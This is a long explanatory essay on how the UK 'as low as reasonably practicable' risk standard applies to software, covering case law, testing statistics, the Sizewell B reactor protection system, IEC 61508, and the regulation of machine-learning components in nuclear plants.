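# Applying "as low as reasonably practicable" to software and autonomous systems, and what carries over to frontier AI

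## What ALARP asks and why software makes it hard

British law requires people whose work puts others at risk to keep that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The standard sets a goal without prescribing how to meet it, so it applies to coal mines, chemical works and nuclear reactors alike. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, enforces it across much of British industry, and engineers have also applied it to railway signalling, military aircraft and self-driving vehicles. Researchers working on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have borrowed the safety case, one of the tools developed around ALARP.

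Applying ALARP means comparing a cost with a risk, which depends on how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Engineers can usually estimate the likelihood for a pump or a valve from records of past failures. They often can't do this for software, and they have argued since at least the 1970s about what to do instead.

### The legal test

The wording comes from mining law. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (a passage underground). An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to do better. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" means less than everything physically possible, according to CASCAIDr's case note (2017). The owner must weigh the degree of risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, whether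 in money, time or trouble. An owner who shows that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, has met the duty. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the test far beyond mines. The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", but HSE applies the same tests to it as to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under section 40, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move that burden to the prosecution. Hansard records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused on the grounds that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what they could practicably do to protect people.

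The comparison therefore favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs, but under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs grossly outweigh the benefits. HSE expresses this bias as a disproportion factor, the largest ratio of cost to benefit that a duty holder must still accept. The factor should rise with the risk, but HSE has no formula for it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls a factor above 10 unlikely even for an explosion that kills twenty people.

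Not all lawyers accept that the disproportion must be "gross". In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled three to two for the employers in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about hearing loss in knitting factories. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* interprets the decision as requiring disproportion, but not gross disproportion. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a passage that calls the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister proposed legislation to replace gross disproportion with a judgement of what is proportionate. The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. World Nuclear News's *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reported that ministers expected to complete the reforms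 by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines.

HSE applies the test within a scheme of three risk regions, which it first set out for nuclear power stations and extended to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). At the top, a risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. At the bottom, it is broadly acceptable, and up-to-date good practice is normally enough. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for some benefit, provided it is ALARP. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, HSE asked operators in the middle region two questions: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? Even placing a risk in a region takes some idea of its likelihood, and many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table that crosses bands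 of likelihood with bands of severity.

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic, because good practice already reflects a weighing of risk against cost. HSE uses "good practice" to mean the standards for controlling a risk that it has recognised as satisfying the law. A company that follows them need not weigh the risk and cost again, although its legal duty remains. It cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. A practice common across an industry does not automatically count as good practice. Courts also give weight to recognised standards. In *Baker*, according to the UK Supreme Court's 2011 summary, employers could rely until the late 1980s on an official code that set the noise limit at 90 decibels, even though some workers suffered hearing damage below that level.

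This shortcut fails for new technology. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors that where no relevant good practice exists, a company should follow existing practice as far as it applies, then work from first principles, comparing the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Common sense is often enough for this, but HSE may want a formal cost-benefit analysis where the technology is new and the possible consequences are serious.

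The duty holder is the person or body that is answerable for the risk and must make these judgements. (The armed forces use the term for named individuals.) HSE disregards a firm's size and finances when it judges what is reasonably practicable, so a duty holder cannot argue that it can't afford a measure. The duty holder has to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards, and only risks that it can control or whose consequences it can mitigate, but it must look at the whole system rather than one hazard or location at a time. HSE may disagree with the duty holder's judgement, and the courts make the final decision.

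### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs £1m and would eliminate, for the 20 years of a plant's life, the risk of an accident that would kill ten people. If the analyst values preventing each death at £2m, the accident represents £20m of harm. With these assumed figures and no discounting, the safeguard's benefit is £20m × 20 years × the annual probability of the accident.

| Annual probability | Benefit over 20 years | Cost divided by benefit |
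|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £4m | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £400,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £40,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £4,000 | 250 |

At an annual probability of 1 in 100, the safeguard's benefit is four times its cost, and the company must fit it. At 1 in 100,000, it costs 250 times what it returns, and no plausible disproportion factor would require it. With a factor of 10, the safeguard is required down to a probability of 1 in 4,000; with a factor of 1, an ordinary cost-benefit test, it is required down to 1 in 400. The legal dispute over the word "gross" therefore moves the threshold by a factor of ten in this case, while the probabilities in the table span a factor of a thousand. An analyst who doesn't know which probability applies cannot tell whether the law requires the safeguard.

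HSE's own example works the same way. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts put its rate at 1 in 100,000 a year over a 25-year life. The benefit of removing the risk entirely comes to £9,283 at 2003 prices, so a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending about £93,000. The result depends on the 1 in 100,000 figure, so HSE asks for a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Its checklist mentions inputs that are uncertain by a factor of three or more. This check works when an engineer has a rough failure rate, but it does little for someone who has no rate to vary.

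### Random and systematic failure

Engineers distinguish between random and systematic equipment failures. A random failure comes from wear or chance, such as when a bearing seizes or a relay sticks. Engineers can't predict which bearing will seize next, but with records from ten thousand bearings they can estimate how many will seize in a year. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur.

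Software failures come from faults in the program, not from wear. Every copy of a faulty program will go wrong on the same input, so a backup computer running the same program offers no protection. Writing the backup separately helps less than one would hope. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently written programs were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than expected.

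Software can have a failure probability between 0 and 1 even though it is deterministic. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, in a 2016 paper that Daniels and Tudor quote and dispute, accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they repeat exactly. But nobody knows when the program will next meet such circumstances. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, compares inputs to balls in an urn, which holds each kind of ball in the proportion in which the software will meet it in service. A few balls trigger a fault. The program treats any given ball the same way every time, but the draw is random. The share of bad balls is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection system fails when it is needed.

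On this account, the probability belongs to a program in a particular environment. If the environment changes, so does the mix of balls, and the old figure no longer holds even if the code has not changed. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on how the software behaved.

### How much testing a claim needs

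The urn model also shows how much testing is needed to support a claim about the failure rate. If the software fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it handles *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the true failure rate is no worse than *p*, a tester needs *n* large enough that software with a failure rate of *p* would have only a 1% chance of passing. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01 gives *n* ≈ 4.6/*p*. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, that is about 46,000 demands without a failure. At 95% confidence the multiplier is about 3, so about 30,000 are enough. The international standard IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level, includes a table built on the same multipliers.

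A single failure makes the test much longer. Suppose the software fails on the 40,000th demand. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new program, and Daniels and Tudor hold that the count must restart from zero, which brings the total to 86,000 demands if nothing else goes wrong. If they leave the fault in and count the failure, the multiplier rises from 4.6 to about 6.6, and they need about 66,000 demands with no second failure. Stopping at 46,000 with one failure would cut their confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure from 99% to about 94%.

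This much testing is feasible for some kinds of software. Ashmore, who worked at the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, calculates that it takes 4.61 million tests to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in a million. His team's test rig ran 320 cases per second on one processor core, so that many tests would take about four hours. The tests count only if they resemble what the software will meet in service, something can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the test hardware matches the real hardware.

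The difficulty grows when the software runs continuously, as a flight control system does, and the claim concerns failures per hour. The 4.61 million is then a number of hours, which is more than 500 years on one machine. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) cites a target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours for the most critical aircraft systems. By the same calculation, that target requires 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Running many copies in parallel shortens the calendar time, but a million copies running for an hour each would not reveal faults that appear only on the second day.

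Two papers from 1993 turned this into a general limit. Ricky Butler and George Finelli used conventional statistics, while Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief on evidence. As Ladkin summarises the second result, testing can leave you confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if you were about that confident before you began. A simple calculation shows why. If you start with no view, so that every failure rate seems equally likely, and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is exactly one half. Ladkin adds that cleverer testing cannot get around the limit, and that you cannot have the prior confidence either, since in 2005 the best developers he knew of still left about one defect in every 25,000 lines of code.

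Rare faults can make up a large share of the errors that customers report. Ladkin cites Edward Adams's study of IBM software from 1975 to 1980, in which a third of the design errors reported by customers were each expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. No realistic test would have found these errors, and customers found them because IBM had so many customers.

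### Should software have a failure rate at all?

The aviation software standard DO-178C, published by the American body RTCA, assigns software to levels, with more rigorous development for the levels at which failure would be worse. It states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. RTCA also declined to give guidance on the published methods for predicting reliability from development data, because it did not have confidence in their results. IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends probabilistic testing.

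Daniels and Tudor side with RTCA. Their best argument is that most programs store information between runs, which breaks the urn's assumption that the chance of success is the same on every draw. Suppose a program has a counter that holds numbers up to 65,535 and then wraps round to zero, producing a wrong output. It will work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. Just before that failure, the arithmetic above would give 99% confidence that its chance of failure per run was below 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020.

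These examples are fair, but the tests in them did not resemble service. A tester who sampled from long runs, including leap days, would catch both faults. This reply is limited, because it requires the tester to know which features of the environment matter, and unknown triggers are what make software dangerous. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception for a simple interlock that stores nothing between demands, and Ladkin urged engineers in 2005 to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates. The two camps are therefore closer than their papers suggest. Both reject a billion-hour claim that rests on testing and leave room for a modest claim about a simple protection system, but they disagree about the wide range of cases in between.

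Aviation's safety record is the other main piece of evidence. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, or to its successor DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. Where software contributed to accidents, the requirements themselves were wrong. In Warsaw in 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway partly because its software, as specified, would not deploy the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear legs registered weight. Daniels and Tudor conclude that following the standard is enough and that formal methods, which prove mathematically that code meets its specification, can do still better. Tudor's company makes a formal-methods tool. The record is impressive, but it took decades of flying to accumulate, and Littlewood and Strigini had said in 1993 that developers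 who reached such reliability would not know it until after a very great deal of operational use. The record is evidence for a mature process applied to familiar kinds of aircraft, so it gives little support to a developer with a novel product and no fleet in service.

Ashmore's main point is that refusing to estimate the probability of software failure can misdirect safety spending under ALARP. He imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 1 in 100 and C with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts who cannot quantify the software often enter a tiny figure for it, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. If the software's actual failure probability is 1 in 100, it and B fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, and money spent on C is misspent. An estimate accurate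 to within a factor of ten would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

### The safety case

When no single number can justify a decision, the duty holder has to argue for it. A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment, as an organised argument backed by evidence. The evidence can include test results, design analysis, proofs, operating history and compliance with standards, and the argument must show how it supports the claim. In some high-hazard industries the operator must submit a safety case to the regulator. HSE can reject a design-stage case if the design does not reduce risks ALARP, or ask the duty holder to consider another option.

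In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement examined real cases from several industries and found a common argument, that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. They show that this does not follow in general. A measure against fire on a submarine may raise the risk of drowning. An operator who is the safeguard against several hazards may be able to attend to only one when they occur together. A software analysis tool may cost too much to justify for any one system but be worth buying for five.

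Their definition avoids this problem by comparing whole designs. A design with risk *R* and cost *C* is ALARP if no alternative has a lower risk *R′* and is either cheaper or reduces risk by enough per extra pound, meaning that (*R* − *R′*)/(*C′* − *C*) exceeds an agreed threshold. The formula depends on *R*, which they distinguish from confidence in an estimate of *R*. More testing of finished software can make the estimate more certain without making the software any less dangerous.

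## Sizewell B: a nuclear protection system that ran on software

Engineers disagree about failure rates for software, but most accept a modest figure for a simple protection system that acts only when something goes wrong. The protection system at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, also acted only on demand, but it was far from simple. In the early 1990s the nuclear regulator had to decide what evidence would justify relying on it.

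### Two protection systems

Sizewell B has two protection systems, which shut the reactor down and start emergency equipment when measured signals move outside set limits (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). The primary system uses computers and covers every fault in the "design basis", the list of faults that the designers had to provide for. The secondary system has no computers, and a minister told MPs that it would cover only the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989).

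Besides comparing readings with limits, the primary system calculates values such as the power per metre of fuel rod, the alignment of the control rods, and the margin left before steam blankets the fuel and stops it cooling properly (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*).

Each system has four channels, and two votes out of four trigger a shutdown. Voting protects well against random failure. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, independently of the others, the system fails only when at least three channels fail together, which happens on about 4 demands in a billion. Voting does not protect against a fault in a program that all four channels share.

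### Why the regulator hesitated

The regulator was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then part of HSE and the forerunner of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In November 1990, a minister said that NII would not permit fuel loading, then planned for December 1993, until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). By October 1991, NII had published its safety requirements for the software (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

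The British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software also raised doubts in an open letter to NII, which The Independent reported. The task force described the 100,000-line program as too long and complex to be completely reliable. It disliked having to depend on every item in the program, and suggested upgrading the hard-wired secondary system.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the government on nuclear safety, explains why testing gives less assurance about software than about physical structures. An engineer who has tested a steel beam at 10 tonnes and at 12 can be fairly sure how it will behave at 11. Software is discontinuous, so success on two inputs gives much less assurance about an input between them, and the effects of a small change are hard to predict.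 The group held that engineers must assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults.

### The evidence

The operator, Nuclear Electric, assembled several kinds of evidence, each aimed at a different way in which the software could be wrong.

*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts used a tool called MALPAS for static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analysis was "retrospective" because the developers had already written the code. The 1998 study group recommended that designers consider from the earliest stages how they will demonstrate safety.

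Static analysis of source code misses any errors the compiler introduces when it produces the version that the reactor's computers run. In 1992, D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric presented a method for showing that the source code matched the contents of the memory chips. A match confirms that the chips hold the program the analysts examined, but it can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

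Dynamic testing runs the program on real equipment. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. In each test, the harness simulates an accident by feeding the system a sequence of sensor signals, and the testers check whether the system responds correctly.

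This makes large numbers of tests slow to run. Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If each simulated accident lasted ten minutes, one rig running day and night for six months would complete about 26,000. With no failures, that would support a probability of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 6,000. A full year would just be enough to support 1 in 10,000, provided the simulated accidents were a fair sample of real ones.

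### The figure and the second system

Ashmore notes that engineers produced numerical estimates of the primary system's reliability in the 1990s. NII did not consider them conclusive. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues described NII's position that no predictive analysis could show that a software-based design met its reliability target, and that no method of dynamic testing was well enough proven to be definitive. The study group gave the prevailing "claim limit" for software as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on demand. This was the lowest failure probability a safety case could claim, however good its evidence, and not a measurement of the Sizewell B software.

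A ceiling like this makes the secondary system important. Suppose the software fails on 1 demand in 10,000. For a fault that occurs once a year, the software alone would leave the reactor unprotected once in 10,000 years on average. Adding a hard-wired system that independently fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would reduce this to once in 10 million years. For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, the software alone would leave the reactor unprotected only once in 100 million years. These illustrative figures show why it could make sense to have the secondary system cover only the more frequent faults. The Computer Society's proposal would have reduced reliance on the software by having the secondary system cover more faults.

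The multiplication works only if the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues rejected claims of extremely high reliability that assume two different software systems fail completely independently. A hard-wired backup is safer in this respect because it runs no software that could contain the same fault, although both systems could still be designed around the same wrong assumption about the plant.

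### Production excellence and independent confidence building

NII accepted that software could not pass the usual tests of integrity, so it applied a "special case procedure" from its *Safety Assessment Principles*. The licensee had to make an argument with several "legs", each supporting the claim in a different way. NII typically looked for recognised standards, a traceable specification, independent verification, commissioning tests on the whole plant, control of later changes, and an independent assessment of the finished product.

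ONR now groups these into two legs, production excellence and independent confidence building. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, defines production excellence as excellence in every aspect of production, from initial specification to commissioned system. Independent confidence building consists of checks by people other than the producers, using methods different from those used in production. If the first leg reveals a weakness in how the developers worked, ONR asks in its guidance for compensating work aimed at that weakness.

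Kuball (2024), of EDF Energy, which now operates Sizewell B, describes how a licensee does this. For the first leg, assessors question the manufacturer to check its processes against the standard IEC 61508. For the second, the licensee or its agent chooses from methods that include static analysis, commissioning tests, records of earlier use, reviews of the software tools and statistical testing. *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins was to check Hinkley Point C's protection software with MALPAS, the tool used at Sizewell B, before any fuel could be loaded.

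The two legs supply evidence of quality in place of a measured failure rate. The safety case also includes a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the plant's risk numerically. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts vary the software's assumed failure probability to find the highest value at which the plant's risk is still tolerable. This establishes how reliable the software needs to be but doesn't measure its actual reliability. They then put the system into one of three safety categories according to its importance, and the category determines how rigorously the licensee must build and check it.

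However, putting the ceiling itself into a plant model can mislead. The ATLAS Consortium, working for ONR, found that analysts lacked guidance on best estimates of software reliability, and that without such estimates software failures could artificially dominate the results. Ashmore's example shows the opposite mistake, in which an implausibly small figure led to spending on the wrong component.

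### How many checks are enough

ALARP applies to the chance that the protection system fails, so in principle the licensee would compare the cost of each further check with the risk it removes. But Littlewood and colleagues reported that nobody could calculate how much a software measure reduced the risk from the plant. Reasonable practicability therefore rested on accepted good practice and engineering judgement. A licensee who wants to omit a static analysis must explain why, taking account of what others have done for systems in the same category.

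This weakens the comparison at the centre of ALARP, and a check that finds no fault adds only confidence. The study group wanted the rules to formally include confidence, and it asked for a definition of an "adequate" safety case that could guide how much checking to require. It also identified the application of ALARP to software as a likely reason a safety case acceptable in one British industry might fail in another.

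Regulators in different countries also differed on how much checking was enough. France had used a digital protection system since 1984, when the first 1,300-megawatt unit at Paluel started up. The French regulator's technical advisers reviewed the documents and methods for a later version, analysed the structure of selected parts of the code, and examined the failure modes of some critical functions. They also assessed the operator's verification plans early in a project, whereas British safety cases tended to evolve as the project went on.

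It is also not entirely clear what the two legs are meant to establish. Adelard, a safety consultancy, found three readings of the official guidance when it wrote ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). On one reading, each leg independently shows that the software is fit for purpose. On another, the first leg shows this and the second probes for weak points. On the third, the first leg covers only the quality of the production process, and the second has to show fitness for purpose. The choice affects how much checking is enough, because on the third reading a weak second leg leaves the claim of fitness for purpose unsupported. Adelard also found no adequate theory linking the result of a technique, such as a clean static analysis, to a particular probability of failure.

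### Applying the checks to learned models

These gaps matter more for a machine-learning component, because industry has less experience to draw on. In the 2021 report, Adelard judged ONR's principles sound but doubted that its detailed guidance could be applied without further interpretation. The table compares the Sizewell B checks with their equivalents for a learned model. The entry on compiled code is an inference from Adelard's points about specifications.

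| Check | On ordinary protection software | On a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Analysts can trace how the code reaches a decision | Covers the supporting software, but analysts usually can't trace the model's decisions |
| Comparison with compiled code | Confirms that the chips hold the program the analysts examined | Can confirm that the plant has the right model, but there is no readable source to examine |
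| Testing every function | Testers work from a written specification | Part of the specification exists only in the training data |
| Statistical testing | Supports a modest claim if the tests resemble service | Possible for a fixed model, but a fair sample of inputs is much harder to obtain |
| Compliance with standards | Established standards exist | Standards are still immature |
| Simple independent backup | Covers the more frequent faults | Works where the backup can recognise a wrong output |

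Statistical testing carries over to learned models better than the other methods because it doesn't require anyone to understand the program. Learned models can also fail often enough for testers to measure the rate easily. Adelard's example is an image classifier that correctly identifies a traffic light 80% of the time, a failure rate 2,000 times the ceiling for protection software. But testers cannot easily show that the rate will hold in conditions they did not sample. Adelard cites a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from an object-detection system, and describes this fragility as a general feature of machine learning. Retraining also produces a new model, which casts doubt on the earlier test results.

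Adelard's later *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, proposes grading AI components by how much a failure would affect safety functions and by whether conventional monitors or a human would notice it. The grading leaves out how often failures occur because Adelard considers this hard to determine. The worst cases are safety-critical components whose errors look plausible, and Adelard says some safety-critical uses may not be feasible.

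This approach extends the division of labour at Sizewell B. Adelard's examples include an AI component that can shut down a plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup, and an AI component with limited control, which a conventional system keeps within hard limits. Adelard would start with such bounded uses and leave fully autonomous systems until later. It also suggests replacing the two legs with "property-based" assurance, in which a developer shows directly that the system has the properties safety requires.

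ONR has been less inclined to change its framework. In 2023, when it reported on its first trial of AI with industry, it said there was little established good practice to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published in May, covers a second project, which lasted seven months and examined two uses of machine learning to interpret images. It found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, and concluded that Britain's goal-setting approach suits AI. The report states that it is not a formal regulatory position.

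ONR acknowledges there that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, and expects operators to keep the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout. It suggests extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until operators understand the risks better. This is practical when no failure rate is available, because an operator can add a safeguard before anyone can say exactly how much it is needed.

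ONR's confidence in its framework does not settle Adelard's criticism of the two legs. The general duty to reduce risk can stay the same while the evidence inspectors ask for changes. The 2023 issue of *Computer Based Safety Systems*, ONR's guide for inspectors on computer-based protection systems, has no technical changes from the previous one, and the next major review is due in December 2026.

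## IEC 61508 as the Health and Safety Executive's benchmark

HSE calls IEC 61508 "the general benchmark of good practice" across industry for safety systems built from instruments, electronics and software. Following good practice normally satisfies ALARP, so a company that meets the standard has most of what it needs to defend its risk, even if it has never measured how often its software fails. Nuclear assessors check a manufacturer's processes against the standard and also want independent checks.

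### From guidance to standard

In the 1980s companies began putting programmable controllers in charge of safety functions, and some did it badly. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), published by the International Labour Organization, lists problems such as poor installation work, documents not properly checked against the plant as built, weak maintenance procedures, and doubts about staff competence.

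HSE consulted on three draft guidance documents in August 1984 (Bell, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems in Safety Related Applications*, 1986). It published guidelines in June 1987, and the responses showed that industry wanted a generic standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, then drafted one, at that time numbered IEC 1508 (Brazendale, 1995). IEC published the software part in 1998. By May 2002 the standard had replaced the 1987 documents as the basis for designing safety systems, although HSE had not yet amended its own guidance (*Safety standards*, Process Engineering, 2002). Other standards now adapt it to particular industries, including BS EN 61511 for process plants such as chemical works.

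### How a level takes the place of a failure rate

The method starts from the hazardous plant, which the standard calls the "equipment under control". As Fowler (2022) explains in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, engineers estimate the risk the plant would pose with no protection and decide what risk is tolerable. The difference is the necessary risk reduction, which they divide among the safeguards. The share assigned to an electronic safety function sets its maximum allowed failure probability, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

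The table gives the bands for functions that act rarely, on demand, and for functions that act often or continuously. The testing columns show how much failure-free experience is needed to establish, with 99% confidence, that a function is no worse than the upper limit of its band.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed on one machine |
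|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 53 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 525 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 5,250 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 52,500 years |

The lowest failure probability in the SIL 4 band is also the lowest that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single electronic system. It is a tenth of the lowest figure that British nuclear practice accepted for software.

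Take a chemical vessel whose control system lets the pressure run too high once every five years. Left alone, the vessel would burst and kill five people. The company decides that it can tolerate a burst once in 100,000 years. A mechanical relief valve, which fails on 1 demand in 100, brings the rate down to once in 500 years. An automatic trip, which senses the pressure and shuts the feed valve, must supply the rest. It may fail on no more than 1 demand in 200, which makes it a SIL 2 function, provided it fails independently of the relief valve. Without the relief valve, the trip would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 20,000, which is SIL 4. (All the figures are invented.)

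The engineers then check the hardware against the 1 in 200 limit, or 0.5%. Suppose the feed valve sticks about once in 50 years and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, it stays stuck for half a year on average, so it would fail on 1% of demands, twice the limit. Testing every three months cuts this to 0.25%. A pressure sensor that fails half as often adds 0.125%, leaving 0.125% for the controller's electronics.

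This sum includes no figure for the software. The developers instead follow the standard's requirements for specification, programming languages, module and integration testing, verification and later changes. The software part includes a guide to selecting techniques. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment grades the techniques by how much protection the function needs against systematic faults. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim the level.

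Suppose the hardware fails on 1 demand in 200, its full allowance, and the software fails on another 1 in 100. The trip is then in the SIL 1 band, and the vessel bursts about once in 33,000 years, three times as often as the company intended. The company could not detect this from the hardware calculation.

Fowler criticises safety practice in rail and air traffic management for concentrating on how reliable a safety function is and neglecting how much risk it removes when it works. A trip that never fails but closes the valve too slowly does not protect the vessel. A trip that acts at the wrong moment can also create a new hazard. The integrity level is meaningful only after someone has established that the function would reduce the risk enough if it worked perfectly.

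### The evidence behind the techniques

The introduction to the draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It nevertheless lets a developer treat the target failure rate as achieved once the function meets every requirement. The requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults are based on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry".

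IEC 61508 links techniques to failure rates by convention. Counts of failures in software built to each level could in principle justify the link, but IEC's explanation relies on judgement and gives no such counts. Adelard found, in work for the nuclear regulator, that no adequate theory connects a technique's result with a failure probability, and that finding applies here too. RTCA faced the same difficulty in aviation and refused to attach failure rates to its software levels.

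The convention is easier to check at lower levels. If 1,000 vessels ran identical trip software and each had a demand every five years, the fleet would meet 200 demands a year. With no failures, the operators would have enough evidence for the upper limit of SIL 2 in a little over two years, SIL 3 in 23 years and SIL 4 in 230. Simulated demands are quicker. At ten minutes each, one test rig could run the 4,600 needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in about a month. A company with a SIL 2 trip could therefore test the software's claimed reliability directly, if its simulations resembled real demands.

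IEC has added explanations and examples to the third edition's annex on "proven in use" evidence, meaning claims based on operating history. The additions could help where operators record every demand and keep the software unchanged.

### Compliant, therefore ALARP?

In *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards*, Ladkin (2019) writes that since the late 1990s HSE has used conformance with IEC 61508 to help decide whether to bring enforcement action after a safety system causes harm. His evidence is partly recollection. HSE officers told him and other specialists several times that HSE did this, and he remembers one, Mark Bowell, saying so on a mailing list whose archive he could not trace. HSE currently describes the standard as the benchmark, which makes his account plausible but does not show how inspectors choose their cases.

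Ladkin argues that even if inspectors do work this way, an English court decides whether a risk is ALARP, not an engineering assessor. He adds that ALARP appears only in an "informative" part of the standard, which users need not follow, because French and German law have different principles for reducing risk. A company can therefore meet every binding requirement of the standard without having considered whether its risks are ALARP.

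IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for any function or a method for choosing one, so the level the vessel's trip needs depends on what risk the company calls tolerable. If the company had tolerated one burst in 10,000 years, the trip could fail on 1 demand in 20, and SIL 1 would be enough. Now suppose that upgrading to the SIL 2 trip costs £15,000. Over 20 years the upgrade would prevent harm worth £18,000, valuing each of the five deaths in a burst at £2m. The benefit exceeds the cost even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The risk with the SIL 1 trip is therefore not ALARP, and the company must upgrade even though that trip complies with the standard.

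The 61508 Association, an industry group that supports the standard, says in its guidance *ALARP Framework* (2019) that engineers often design a plant and then work out which instrumented functions would make it safe enough. It asks whether that approach is itself ALARP, since a safer process might have needed fewer of those functions. The Association's chair wrote in the foreword that hazardous industries typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project.

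The opposite argument, that a company has done enough because nobody could prove more, also has problems. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, Ladkin sketched a defence that he said someone had used in court. The developer argues that its methods and experience support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, although the contract asked for a lower rate. Showing a rate of 1 in a million hours would take some 45 million hours of unchanged operation, which the developer says is not reasonably practicable, so the existing estimate satisfies ALARP. Ladkin's figure is about ten times too high, but the correct one, 4.6 million hours, is hardly more practicable.

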